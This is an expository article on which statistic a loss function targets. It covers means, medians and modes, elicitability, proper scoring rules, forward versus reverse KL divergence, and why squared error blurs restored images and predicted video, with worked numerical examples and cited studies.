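# Which statistic a loss function estimates: mean-seeking, mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives

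## What a loss function estimates: means, medians, modes and whole distributions

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction a model makes, and training adjusts the model to make the average of that number over the data small. The choice of loss matters mainly when an input has more than one plausible output, which is usually the case. For example, a low-resolution photograph fits many sharp ones, and a half-finished sentence has thousands of sensible endings. When a model returns a single answer, the loss determines which summary of the possible outcomes it learns, such as their average, the middle one or the most common one. Other models return a whole distribution, which gives a probability for every possible outcome, and the loss then determines which mismatches with the true distribution are penalised most.

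Researchers often trace a model's failures to the choice of loss function. They attribute blurred images to squared error, and a model's producing only a few kinds of output to the direction of the KL divergence. Checking these explanations takes a little mathematics, most of which can be shown with a sample of five numbers.

### Three summaries of five numbers

Take the data 1, 1, 2, 6, 10, and a model so simple that it returns the same number $c$ every time. Under squared error, an outcome $Y$ costs $(Y-c)^2$. Write $\mu$ for the mean of $Y$ and split the error at $\mu$:

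$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-c)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-\mu)^2] + 2(\mu-c)\,\mathbb{E}[Y-\mu] + (\mu-c)^2$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean cancel on average. The first term is the variance of $Y$, which doesn't depend on $c$. The last term, $(\mu-c)^2$, is zero only when $c=\mu$. So the best constant under squared error is the mean, which is 4 here.

For absolute error, $|Y-c|$, moving $c$ slightly to the right increases the distance to every outcome on its left by the size of the step and reduces the distance to every outcome on its right by the same amount. The total error therefore falls as long as more outcomes lie to the right, and it stops falling when the two sides balance, at the median. In the sample, the median is 2, with the two 1s below it and 6 and 10 above.

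The 0-1 loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, no matter how close the wrong answer is. Its average is the probability that $Y$ differs from $c$, so the best constant is the mode, the most common value, which is 1 here.

| Constant prediction | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (mean) | 12.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 (median) | 16.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
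| 1 (mode) | 21.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The mean, 4, has the lowest squared error, but it never occurs in the data, so it is wrong every time under the 0-1 loss. It is the only one of the three that depends on how far away the extreme values are. If the 10 were replaced by 100, the mean would rise to 22, while the median and the mode would not change.

The pinball loss is an asymmetric version of absolute error that penalizes underestimates by $\alpha$ per unit and overestimates by $1-\alpha$ per unit. By the same stepping argument, the best prediction is the $\alpha$-quantile, the point with a fraction $\alpha$ of the outcomes below it. With $\alpha=0.9$, the loss penalizes underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, and the best prediction is a value that 90% of outcomes fall below.

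### Predictions that depend on an input

A model takes an input $X$ and returns $f(X)$. Its overall loss is the average, over inputs, of the expected loss at each input. If $f$ is flexible enough to choose its output separately for every input, it minimizes the overall loss by returning the best constant for each one. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2022) gives this argument for any loss. Minimizing squared error therefore gives the conditional mean, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes for that input, and minimizing absolute error gives the conditional median.

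For squared error the algebra of the constant case carries over. With $m(X)$ for the conditional mean,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(X))^2] = \mathbb{E}[(m(X)-f(X))^2] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]$$

A bigger network or a longer training run can shrink only the term that contains $f$. The other term depends only on how much the outcome varies once the input is known, so it sets a minimum loss. Chen (2026) points out in *The conditional-mean barrier* that a model that explains 70 percent of the variance may therefore already estimate the conditional mean perfectly, in which case no method that targets the mean can explain the other 30 percent.

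In Chen's main example, the outcome at each input $x$ is $a(x)$ or $b(x)$, each with probability one half. The conditional mean is the midpoint, which never occurs where $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ differ. The midpoint is still the exact optimum of the loss, so a model that returns it has not failed in training. The same effect across thousands of pixels produces blurred images.

Chen proves that feeding the model random noise as well, so that it can return $a$ on some runs and $b$ on others, does not fix the problem under squared error. The expected loss gains an extra term, the variance of the model's own output across the noise, and the optimum brings that variance to zero. In the two-branch case, a model that tosses a fair coin between $a$ and $b$ reproduces the true distribution exactly and has an expected loss of $(a-b)^2/2$. A model that always returns the midpoint is never right, but its expected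 loss is half as large, $(a-b)^2/4$.

### Matching losses to statistics

A good forecaster can look bad when scored with a loss that doesn't match the statistic they forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) simulates three forecasters predicting a volatile asset price. A statistician who knows the process that generates the data forecasts the true conditional mean each day, while an optimist always forecasts 5 and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist has the lowest relative error, which is the miss divided by the forecast. The statistician does worse on these measures because the mean doesn't minimize either expected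 loss. Expected absolute error is minimized by the median, which is only 0.455 times the mean in this skewed distribution, and forecasting it lowers the absolute error to 0.86.

Gneiting's vocabulary is now standard. A loss, or "scoring function", is *consistent* for a statistic if, for every true distribution in a stated class, forecasting that statistic gives an expected loss at least as low as any other forecast. It is *strictly* consistent if no other forecast does equally well. A statistic is *elicitable* if it has a strictly consistent loss, which means a model can learn it by minimising an average loss.

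The mean has many such losses besides squared error. Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild regularity conditions, the losses consistent for the mean are exactly the Bregman losses,

$$S(c,y)=\varphi(y)-\varphi(c)-\varphi'(c)(y-c)$$

where $\varphi$ is a convex function. Geometrically, $S$ is the gap at $y$ between the curve $\varphi$ and its tangent at $c$. The choice $\varphi(t)=t^2$ gives squared error. One direction of the proof takes a line: the expected loss of forecasting $c$ exceeds that of forecasting $\mu$ by $\varphi(\mu)-\varphi(c)-\varphi'(c)(\mu-c)$, and a convex curve never falls below its tangents. The Poisson deviance, common in models of counts, belongs to this family, so switching to it from squared error leaves the target where it was.

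Quantiles have their own family of losses, $(\mathbb{1}\{c\ge y\}-\alpha)(g(c)-g(y))$, where $g$ is non-decreasing and the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{c\ge y\}$ is 1 if $c\ge y$ and 0 otherwise. These losses are piecewise linear after $g$ rescales the axis, and setting $g(t)=t$ gives the pinball loss.

Two losses can estimate the same statistic without being interchangeable. For example, two losses consistent for the mean can rank a pair of imperfect forecasts in opposite orders, and Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) stress in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal.

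Some statistics have no consistent loss. One test, due to Osband, is to mix two distributions that have the same value of the statistic. If the statistic is elicitable, the mixture must have that value too. The variance fails this test because an outcome that is always 0 and an outcome that is always 1 both have variance zero, but an even mixture of them has variance 1/4. However, as Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021) describe in *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts*, the variance is elicitable jointly with the mean, so a model can learn both at once.

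For discrete outcomes, minimizing the average 0-1 loss gives the mode. For a continuous quantity, however, every exact value has probability zero, so every forecast has an average 0-1 loss of 1. If a forecast instead counts as right when it lands within some tolerance of the outcome, the best forecast, as Gneiting notes, is the midpoint of the most probable interval of the corresponding width. It approaches the mode only as the tolerance shrinks. Gneiting left open whether another loss would work. In 2014 Heinrich proved that none does if the true distribution may have any density. The idea, as Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler explain in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021), is that the highest peak of a density can be so narrow that it holds almost no probability, so no number of samples guarantees that one of them fell near it.

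Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler extend the result to continuous densities with a single peak, so it is not confined to pathological cases. They start with a flat distribution on an interval. For any two points in the interval, densities that peak at either one can come arbitrarily close to this flat distribution. A strictly consistent loss would have to favor each point for the densities that peak there, so the two forecasts must have the same expected loss under the flat distribution. Applying this to every interval that contains both points, they conclude that the loss does not depend on the forecast. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, also rule out learning a few other statistics and computing the mode from those. So when a model of a continuous quantity settles on a peak of its data, the reason cannot be a loss on single predictions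 whose optimum is the mode for every such distribution.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A model can also return a distribution $q$, with a probability (or a density) $q(y)$ for each outcome. The usual loss is then the log loss, $-\log q(y)$, which is larger when the model gave less probability to the outcome that occurred. For the five numbers, the best model under log loss matches their frequencies, with probability 0.4 on the value 1 and 0.2 on each of 2, 6 and 10, rather than reducing them to a single summary.

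A loss on distributions is a *proper scoring rule* if, when outcomes come from a distribution $p$, predicting $p$ has an expected loss no higher than predicting any other distribution (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). It is strictly proper if $p$ is the only optimum. Some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), flip the sign, so the forecaster maximises the score. Log loss, the Brier score (squared error applied to the probability of a yes-or-no event) and the continuous ranked probability score that meteorologists use are all strictly proper.

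Some reasonable-looking losses are not minimized by the true distribution. One example is $1-q(y)$, the probability that a sample from the model differs from the outcome $y$. On the five numbers, a model that matches the true frequencies has an average loss of 0.72, while a model that always answers 1 has an average loss of 0.6. This is the 0-1 loss applied to a random guess from the model, and its optimum is again the mode.

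### KL divergence and its two directions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

with an integral in place of the sum for densities. It is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen under $p$. Otherwise it is never negative, because $\log t\le t-1$ implies $\sum p\log(q/p)\le\sum p\,(q/p-1)\le 0$, and it is zero only if $p=q$.

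The two arguments do not play the same part, since the average runs over samples from whichever distribution stands first. Let $p$ be the target distribution and $q$ the model. *Forward* KL is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, an average over what the target produces. *Reverse* KL is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, an average over what the model produces. The five numbers show the difference, with natural logarithms and the true frequencies as the target:

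| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1 | infinite | 0.92 |
| True frequencies scaled to 0.9, with 0.1 on the value 3 | 0.11 | infinite |
| 0.25 on each of 1, 2, 6 and 10 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

A model that always answers 1 leaves out 2, 6 and 10, so its penalty under forward KL is unlimited. Its penalty under reverse KL is small, because it never produces an outcome that the target lacks. The model that puts a tenth of its probability on 3, a value absent from the data, has a small penalty under forward KL and an unlimited one under reverse KL. Textbooks therefore call forward KL mode-covering, because minimizing it tends to put probability wherever the target has some, even if that also fills the gaps. They call reverse KL mode-seeking, because minimizing it tends to concentrate probability on one or a few peaks, even if the others are lost.

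Maximum likelihood, the standard way to train a model that returns probabilities, minimises the forward direction. It picks the model under which the observed data are most probable. The data's probability is a product over examples, so taking the logarithm, dividing by the number of examples and changing the sign turns it into the average log loss. For a large sample this average approaches its expectation, and

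$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q(y)]=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+H(p)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the model $q$, so any $q$ that minimises the expected log loss also minimises forward KL. The same holds for each input to a conditional model, including a language model that predicts the next word from the words before it.

Reverse KL can't be computed this way from a dataset, because it requires $\log p(y)$ at the outcomes the model produces, and a dataset supplies samples from $p$, not values of $p$. More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel note that among the f-divergences, a large family of ways to compare two distributions by their ratio, only KL comes from a proper scoring rule, and only in the forward direction. Reverse KL therefore tends to appear where the target is available as a formula, at least up to a constant, and seldom where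 there are only examples to learn from.

### Squared error as a likelihood

Squared error looks like a loss on single numbers, but it is also a case of maximum likelihood. Let the model's prediction at $x$ be a Gaussian, or bell curve, with centre $f(x)$ and a fixed width $\sigma$. Its log loss is

$$-\log q(y\mid x)=\frac{(y-f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, the last term is a constant and the factor $1/2\sigma^2$ only changes the scale, so the $f$ that minimises this loss also minimises squared error. (Absolute error corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp point at its centre and heavier tails.) The average that squared error returns is thus the forward-KL optimum within a very small family of distributions, the Gaussians of one fixed width. In Chen's two-branch example, the target has two spikes, and the best-fitting Gaussian is centred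 at the midpoint between them. A Gaussian fitted to two peaks is the standard illustration of this compromise.

Forward KL alone therefore does not produce averages. If the model can place two spikes, the optimum under the same objective is the two spikes, each with half the probability.

### When the direction can matter

The same holds for reverse KL. The divergence in either direction is zero exactly when the model equals the target. So if both objectives have the same target and the model can represent it, they share a single optimum, where the model covers every peak and leaves the gaps empty.

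Forward and reverse KL select different models when the target lies outside a restricted family. If the only available models are the one that always answers 1 and the one that misplaces some probability on 3, forward KL selects the second and reverse KL selects the first. If the true frequencies are also available, both select those.

Two objectives that agree on the best model can also produce different models when training stops before the optimum, because time runs out or the optimiser stalls. They still rank the other models differently, so training can take a different path under each. The difference is smaller near the target, where both directions of the KL divergence are approximately $\tfrac12\sum (q-p)^2/p$. This is why the model with 0.25 on every value has nearly the same score in both columns of the table. Far from the target, one direction can be infinite while the other is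 below 1.

An explanation that attributes missing outcomes to reverse KL, or invented ones to forward KL, is therefore incomplete unless it also identifies what kept the model from matching the target.

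## Fitting one bell curve to data with two peaks

The standard illustration of the two directions of KL fits a single-peaked model to a target with two peaks. Here the target $p$ is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −2 and +2, each with standard deviation 0.5. The model $q$ is a single Gaussian with free mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. No choice of $m$ and $\sigma^2$ gives $q$ two peaks, so $q$ cannot match $p$ exactly, and minimising the two directions of KL can give different best fits.

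### The best fit under forward KL

Minimising forward KL is the same as minimising the expected log loss, which for a Gaussian is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q(y)]=\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[(y-m)^2]}{2\sigma^2}$$

The best $m$ is the target's mean, 0, for any value of $\sigma$, by the same argument as for squared error. With $m=0$, the expectation on the right equals the target's variance $v$, and setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives $\sigma^2=v$. The spread within each peak contributes $0.5^2=0.25$ to the variance and the distance of the peaks from the mean contributes $2^2=4$, so the best fit has mean 0 and variance 4.25.

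The fitted curve's density is highest at 0, where it is about 700 times the target's. About 37% of the fitted curve's samples fall between −1 and 1, compared with about 2% of the target's.

The obvious alternative is to fit the Gaussian to one peak and ignore the other. The table compares the two fits by KL divergence, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Samples between −1 and 1 |
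|---|---|---|---|
| Wide fit: mean 0, variance 4.25 | 0.72 | 2.10 | 37% |
| One-peak fit: mean 2, variance 0.25 | 15.3 | 0.69 | 2% |
| The target itself | 0 | 0 | 2% |

Forward KL favours the wide fit by a large margin, and reverse KL favours the one-peak fit.

### Zero-avoiding and zero-forcing

Forward KL averages $\log(p/q)$ over samples from the target. Half of those samples lie around −2, eight standard deviations from the centre of the one-peak fit, and $\log(p/q)$ averages about 31 nats over them. If $q$ were zero there, forward KL would be infinite. It is therefore *zero-avoiding*, meaning that its optimum never gives zero probability to something the target can produce.

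In the gap around 0, $p(y)$ is nearly zero, so the model's behaviour there adds almost nothing to the average. The probability that the wide fit places in the gap raises the loss only by leaving less for the peaks. If a model places a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its probability where the target has none and distributes the rest in proportion to the target, its forward KL is $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, or 0.46 nats for a fraction of 37%. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives the extreme example of a model that outputs noise 99% of the time and samples from a good model the other 1%. Its log loss is at most $\log 100\approx 4.61$ nats worse than the good model's, while the losses of different models of 32-by-32-pixel images can differ by thousands of nats.

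Reverse KL averages $\log(q/p)$ over samples from the model instead of the data. A sample from the wide fit that lands at 0 adds about 6.6 nats. The penalty grows without limit as $p(y)$ goes to zero, so the optimal model must be zero wherever the target is zero. Reverse KL is therefore called *zero-forcing*. A missing peak contributes nothing to the average, because the model never samples from it, but here too there is an indirect penalty. If the model cuts away a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target and scales up the rest, its reverse KL is $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$.

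Dropping half of the target therefore gives a reverse KL of $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats, however far away the lost peak is. The forward KL from dropping it rises with the square of the distance. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves more generally that for mixtures whose components do not overlap, copying only component $i$, with weight $\pi_i$, gives a reverse KL of $-\log\pi_i$. The best single component to copy is therefore the one with the largest weight.

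### Minka's family of divergences

The two directions are points on a continuous scale. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, used a family of divergences with a parameter $\alpha$. For distributions that integrate to one, it is

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{1-\int p(y)^{\alpha}\,q(y)^{1-\alpha}\,dy}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

The $\alpha$-divergence approaches reverse KL as $\alpha\to 0$ and forward KL as $\alpha\to 1$. Minka fitted one Gaussian to a mixture of a tall, narrow peak and a short, wide one. At large negative values of $\alpha$, the fit covered only the peak with more total probability, even if the other was taller. As $\alpha$ increased, the fit spread over both peaks, and most of the change happened around $\alpha=0.5$.

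Minka called divergences with $\alpha\ge 1$ *inclusive*, a term from earlier work by Frey and colleagues, and those with $\alpha<1$ *exclusive*. The 2007 blog post *Minimizing KL divergences* pairs "exclusive" with "zero-forcing" and "inclusive" with "zero-avoiding". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) adds "mass-covering", a common variant of "mode-covering", for forward KL.

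Minka gives a second example with two binary variables. Let $x$ be 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, and let $y$ always equal $x$. The model must treat $x$ and $y$ as independent. Under forward KL, the best model gives each variable its correct probabilities, so it puts 6/16 of its probability on the pairs (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur. Under reverse KL, the best model puts all its probability on (1,1) and misses the pair (0,0), which has probability 1/4 under the target.

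Minka concluded, "None of the approximations is inherently superior." The forward fit preserves the probabilities of each variable taken alone, while the reverse fit keeps mismatched pairs impossible. A model that treats the variables as independent cannot do both.

### When reverse KL covers both peaks

When the two peaks have equal weight, a one-peak fit at −2 is exactly as good as one at +2, so the starting point of training decides which one a model reaches. Small changes in the target break the tie. If the right-hand peak has weight 0.51, fitting it gives a loss of 0.67 nats and fitting the other gives 0.71, so the best fit leaves out 49% of the data. The best fit therefore jumps from one peak to the other as the weight crosses 0.5. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) compares this jump to a phase transition in physics. Raising the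 right-hand peak's weight from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the mean of the forward-KL fit only from 0 to 0.04.

Reverse KL also has a local minimum at a wide Gaussian. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) derives two conditions that the best Gaussian under reverse KL must satisfy. Averaged over the model's samples, the slope of $\log p$ must be zero and its curvature must be $-1/\sigma^2$. The one-peak fits satisfy both almost exactly, but so does a Gaussian centred at 0 with standard deviation 1.74. Its reverse KL is 1.87 nats, far from the best, yet any small change to its mean or width increases it. Training that starts from a wide model can therefore get stuck at this fit between the peaks, even though its objective is mode-seeking.

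When the two peaks are widened until their standard deviation exceeds about 0.71, with the centres still at −2 and +2, the wide Gaussian becomes the one with the lowest reverse KL. When each peak has a standard deviation of 0.75, the best Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.88, and about 40% of its samples land between −1 and 1, where the target has 9% of its probability. Minimising reverse KL then fills the gap between the peaks much as minimising forward KL does, because the target density in the gap is no longer close enough to zero to produce a large penalty.

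Sheng and colleagues find the same dependence on distance in two dimensions. They study variational inference, which approximates a distribution known by formula with a simpler one, usually by minimising reverse KL. Their models treat the coordinates as independent, as in Minka's example with $x$ and $y$, but each coordinate's distribution can have any shape. The target has unit-variance peaks at $(-m,-m)$ and $(m,m)$, and the fitted model clearly loses one peak at $m=3$ but not at 1 or 2.

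The reason is again the restriction to independent coordinates. A model with probability at both lower left and upper right must also put some at upper left and lower right, where a target with well-separated peaks has almost none. If the model can also rotate its axes by 45 degrees, one axis runs through both peaks and the target is Gaussian along the other, so a product of two independent distributions reproduces the target exactly. The optimum under reverse KL then has two peaks instead of one, even though the target and the divergence are the same.

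*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) fits a two-peaked target first with a single Gaussian and then with a categorical model, which has a separate adjustable probability for each of many possible values. The Gaussian shows the textbook contrast, spreading over both peaks under forward KL and settling on one under reverse KL, but the categorical model covers both peaks under either.

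### A flexible model can still lose a peak

Even when a loss has the right optimum, training may not reach it. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, trained several models on reverse KL to match two unit-variance Gaussians in the plane, with weights 1/3 and 2/3. One model was a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes simple noise through invertible steps and can represent both peaks. When the centres were 2.5 units from the origin, the trained flow covered both peaks. At 3.1 units, it formed two clouds at first, but one disappeared during training.

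A mixture of two Gaussians, which can match this target exactly, also failed. One component settled on a peak and the other's weight fell to zero. When the researchers fixed the weights at their correct values, both components could still move to the same peak. Their analysis of a simplified version with fixed weights shows that a collapsed state becomes stable when the peaks are more than a critical distance apart. The starting positions then decide whether training ends there or at the target.

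The gradients suggest how this happens. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the gradient of each KL direction with respect to the scores of a model that computes a score for each outcome and turns the scores into probabilities. For forward KL, the gradient is $q-p$. For reverse KL, it is the log-ratio $\log(q/p)$, minus its average over the model, multiplied by $q$. If two outcomes each have a true probability of 1/2 and the model gives the second only 1 in 10,000, the forward gradient on the second score is about −0.5, while the reverse gradient is about −0.0009, more than 500 times weaker. Both push the second outcome's probability up, but the reverse push is very weak when the model gives that outcome almost no probability.

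So the direction of KL can matter for a flexible model by changing the path of training rather than the optimum. Some evidence from language models fits this. The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) describes early experiments that accidentally minimised reverse KL and rapidly collapsed. Compared with the usual training, they gave more similar outputs, a lower reverse KL and a higher forward KL. The post gives no figures for the collapse, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments with two peaks.

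### From the example to generative models

In 2015 two papers used this kind of fit to explain the behaviour of generative models, which produce new images or text. In one, Theis and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian, with equal spread in every direction, to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The maximum-likelihood fit put a lot of probability where there was no data. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from the data and from the model to an even mixture of the two, fitted one peak well and ignored the rest of the data. They suggested that a model trained by maximum likelihood is more likely to produce atypical samples. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) later used the same picture to warn more generally that likelihood-based methods are most likely to fail by "filling in" the regions between peaks.

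Theis and colleagues applied this contrast only to models that cannot match the data distribution, and did not treat either trade-off as the right one. Compression needs a model that gives enough probability to every plausible image, but a program that fills in a missing part of a photograph may need only one plausible answer.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, went further and argued that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective when the goal is realistic samples. The argument starts from a person who looks at samples and judges whether they seem natural. Huszár assumes that a sample looks worse the more it surprises the viewer, and measures surprise by $-\log P_{\text{viewer}}(y)$, where $P_{\text{viewer}}$ is the viewer's own sense of how probable each image or sentence is. If the viewer has learned the true distribution $p$, the average surprise of a model's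 samples is $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log p(y)]$. A model could minimise this by always producing the single most likely output. To prevent that, Huszár adds a reward for the entropy of the model's output, and the sum is exactly reverse KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log p(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log q(y)]$$

For the two-peak target, samples from the wide fit have an average surprise of 4.24 nats, so the viewer would notice a problem. Samples from the one-peak fit average 1.42 nats, the same as samples from the target itself, and a model that always returned 2 would have an even lower average of 0.92. A viewer who judges samples one at a time cannot detect a missing peak. The argument therefore supports a strong penalty on implausible samples, but the preference for variety comes from the added entropy term, which is not derived from the viewer's judgement.

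Reverse KL cannot be computed from examples alone, so Huszár recommends training on a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. Adversarial training can approximate this divergence, which tends to either direction of KL as a weight changes. Huszár also suggests that the single-Gaussian picture explains why recurrent networks, the main text generators of the time, sometimes produced implausible sequences. This explanation holds only if the networks could not match the distribution of real text. Huszár acknowledges that the two directions of KL differ in their errors under "severe model misspecification", but does not measure how severe the misspecification was in these networks.

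### "Mean-seeking" and "mode-covering"

"Mean-seeking" and "mode-covering" both describe forward KL, and both are accurate in the two-peak example because the best Gaussian is centred on the target's mean and wide enough to reach both peaks. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* uses "mean-seeking" for this Gaussian case, where the fit matches the target's mean and covariance. *Optimal approximation error approach in Bayesian inverse problems* (2026) applies the term to forward KL in general, which is misleading for other families.

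Because a mixture of two Gaussians can match the target exactly, its forward-KL optimum covers both modes and puts almost no probability near the mean, so "mode-covering" describes it accurately.

If the model is instead a single Gaussian with its standard deviation fixed at 0.5, the optimum is still centred at 0, where its forward KL is 7.3 nats, compared with 15.3 when centred on either peak. About 95% of its samples fall between −1 and 1, and its density at each peak is about 1/3000 of its maximum. It is still zero-avoiding in the strict sense, since a Gaussian density is never zero, but in practice it covers neither peak. "Mean-seeking" describes this result accurately, and this fixed-width model is the one that squared error fits.

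## Why squared error blurs restored images and predicted video

A digital image is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The squared error of a predicted image is the sum of its pixels' squared errors, so the output that minimizes it sets every pixel to its conditional mean. When many sharp images fit the same input, this output is their pixel-by-pixel average, which is usually blurry.

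Suppose a picture is black on the left and white on the right, and the input only locates the boundary to within ten pixels. The mean of each pixel is the probability that the boundary lies to its left, so the best prediction under squared error is a gradual ramp from black to white. *AVAE* (2020) uses a similar uncertain edge to explain blur. Absolute error gives a sharp edge near the middle of the range, because the median of each pixel is either black or white. But if a thin white line could be in any of ten positions, each pixel is black with probability 0.9. The median is then black everywhere and the line disappears, while squared error leaves a faint grey band.

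### Predicting the next frame of a video

Video prediction has this problem because a moving scene can continue in many ways. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun argued in *Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error* (2015) that squared error inherently produces blurry predictions, because a pixel equally likely to take either of two values is predicted to be their midpoint, as in Chen's two-branch example. They added that the blur gets worse as predictions extend further into the future.

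Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun trained networks to predict a video frame from the previous four and tried three remedies for blur. The first was a multi-scale design, which predicts a tiny version of the frame and then refines it at higher resolutions. This mainly addressed a separate problem, that convolutional networks link only nearby pixels. The second was a "gradient difference" loss, which compares the contrast between neighbouring pixels in the predicted and real frames, so it penalises a soft edge where the real one is hard. The third was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell real frames from predicted ones. The second network can easily detect a frame that averages two possible futures, but a frame showing just one of them is harder to tell from a real one.

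Mathieu and colleagues tested the networks on 378 videos and scored only the moving areas, since static ones are trivial to predict. Their main measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale that rises by 10 decibels each time squared error falls tenfold.

| Training loss or baseline | PSNR, first frame | PSNR, second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 27.6 | 22.5 |
| Absolute error | 28.7 | 23.8 |
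| Absolute error and gradient difference | 29.4 | 24.9 |
| Adversarial and gradient difference, with further training on larger patches | 31.5 | 28.0 |
| Copying the last frame | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Moving the last frame's pixels along their estimated paths | 31.6 | 28.2 |

The averaging argument doesn't fully explain these results. PSNR is based on squared error, so a network at the optimum of squared error should do well on it, but Mathieu and colleagues noted that the networks trained on squared error scored worst. The one in the table did worse than copying the last frame, which it could in principle have learned to do. Some of the gap may come from the logarithm in PSNR, which lets a few nearly perfect frames raise the average score a lot. But the network was probably far from its optimum on the test videos, which came from a different dataset than most of the training data. The other losses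 may therefore have helped by making training more effective, as well as by changing its target.

### Comparing a network with an average of samples

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer*, tested more directly whether a network trained on squared error returns the average. The task was to enlarge photographs from 64 by 64 pixels to 256 by 256 (super-resolution). They produced 100 enlargements of each input with a diffusion model, which can generate a different sharp image each time, and averaged them to estimate the conditional mean. They then trained a separate network on the same task with squared error.

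The network's outputs had a PSNR of 37.5 decibels against the average of the samples, but only 27.3 against the true image. The average scored 27.6 against the true image, so the network was close to the average and both were about equally far from the true image. This is good evidence for the averaging explanation, although the diffusion model's samples only approximate the real range of possibilities. The network's design was also a smaller version of the diffusion model's, so the two may share some errors.

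### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that replacing squared error with a better measure of similarity between images can reduce blur only to a limited extent, whichever measure is chosen. They distinguish *distortion*, the average dissimilarity between a restored image and its original, from *perceptual quality*, which depends on how closely the distribution of restored images matches that of natural images. If the two distributions are identical, no observer can do better than chance at telling restored images from real ones.

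Their simplest example has an original value $X$ of −1, 0 or 1 and a measurement $Y$ that adds Gaussian noise with variance 1. Suppose −1 and 1 each have probability 0.4 and 0 has probability 0.2. Given a measurement of 0.5, the probabilities of −1, 0 and 1 become about 0.197, 0.268 and 0.535. The best estimate under squared error is the mean of this distribution, about 0.34, which is not a possible original value. Across all measurements, the estimates spread over the whole range between −1 and 1 instead of taking only the three original values.

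Minimizing the 0-1 loss avoids such in-between values by selecting the most likely original, which is 1 in this case. But it selects 1 for every positive measurement and −1 for every negative one, so it never returns 0, although 0 is the right answer a fifth of the time. This happens whenever 1 and −1 are each more than about 1.65 times as probable as 0.

Blau and Michaeli showed the same two failures with images. They added noise to pictures drawn at random from a set of 54,000 handwritten MNIST digits and 5,400 blank images. The squared-error estimates were blurry mixtures of digits. The estimates under 0-1 loss were sharp, but more of them were blank as the noise increased. Only one picture in eleven in the set was blank, but the blank pictures were all identical, so the prior probability of the blank image was 5,400 times that of any particular digit image. Under heavy noise, the noisy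 picture carries too little information to outweigh that difference.

A loss can preserve the distribution in a particular case. If 0 never occurs in the three-value example, the restorer that minimizes the 0-1 loss returns −1 and 1 equally often, as it should. But Blau and Michaeli proved that if the input doesn't determine the original and the loss has a unique best restorer, an arbitrarily small change in the data can make the distribution of outputs wrong.

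The proof uses the fact that the best output for an input depends only on which originals could have produced it, not on how common that input is. If some inputs become slightly more common, the distribution of originals and the distribution of outputs both shift. The two shifts match for every such change only if the outputs for each input have the same distribution as its possible originals. When a loss has a unique optimum, the optimal restorer returns a single output for each input, so it cannot reproduce several possible originals. Some losses, such as those that compare images by the internal features of a trained network, have several equally good outputs for an input, but then at least one optimal restorer produces outputs with the wrong distribution.

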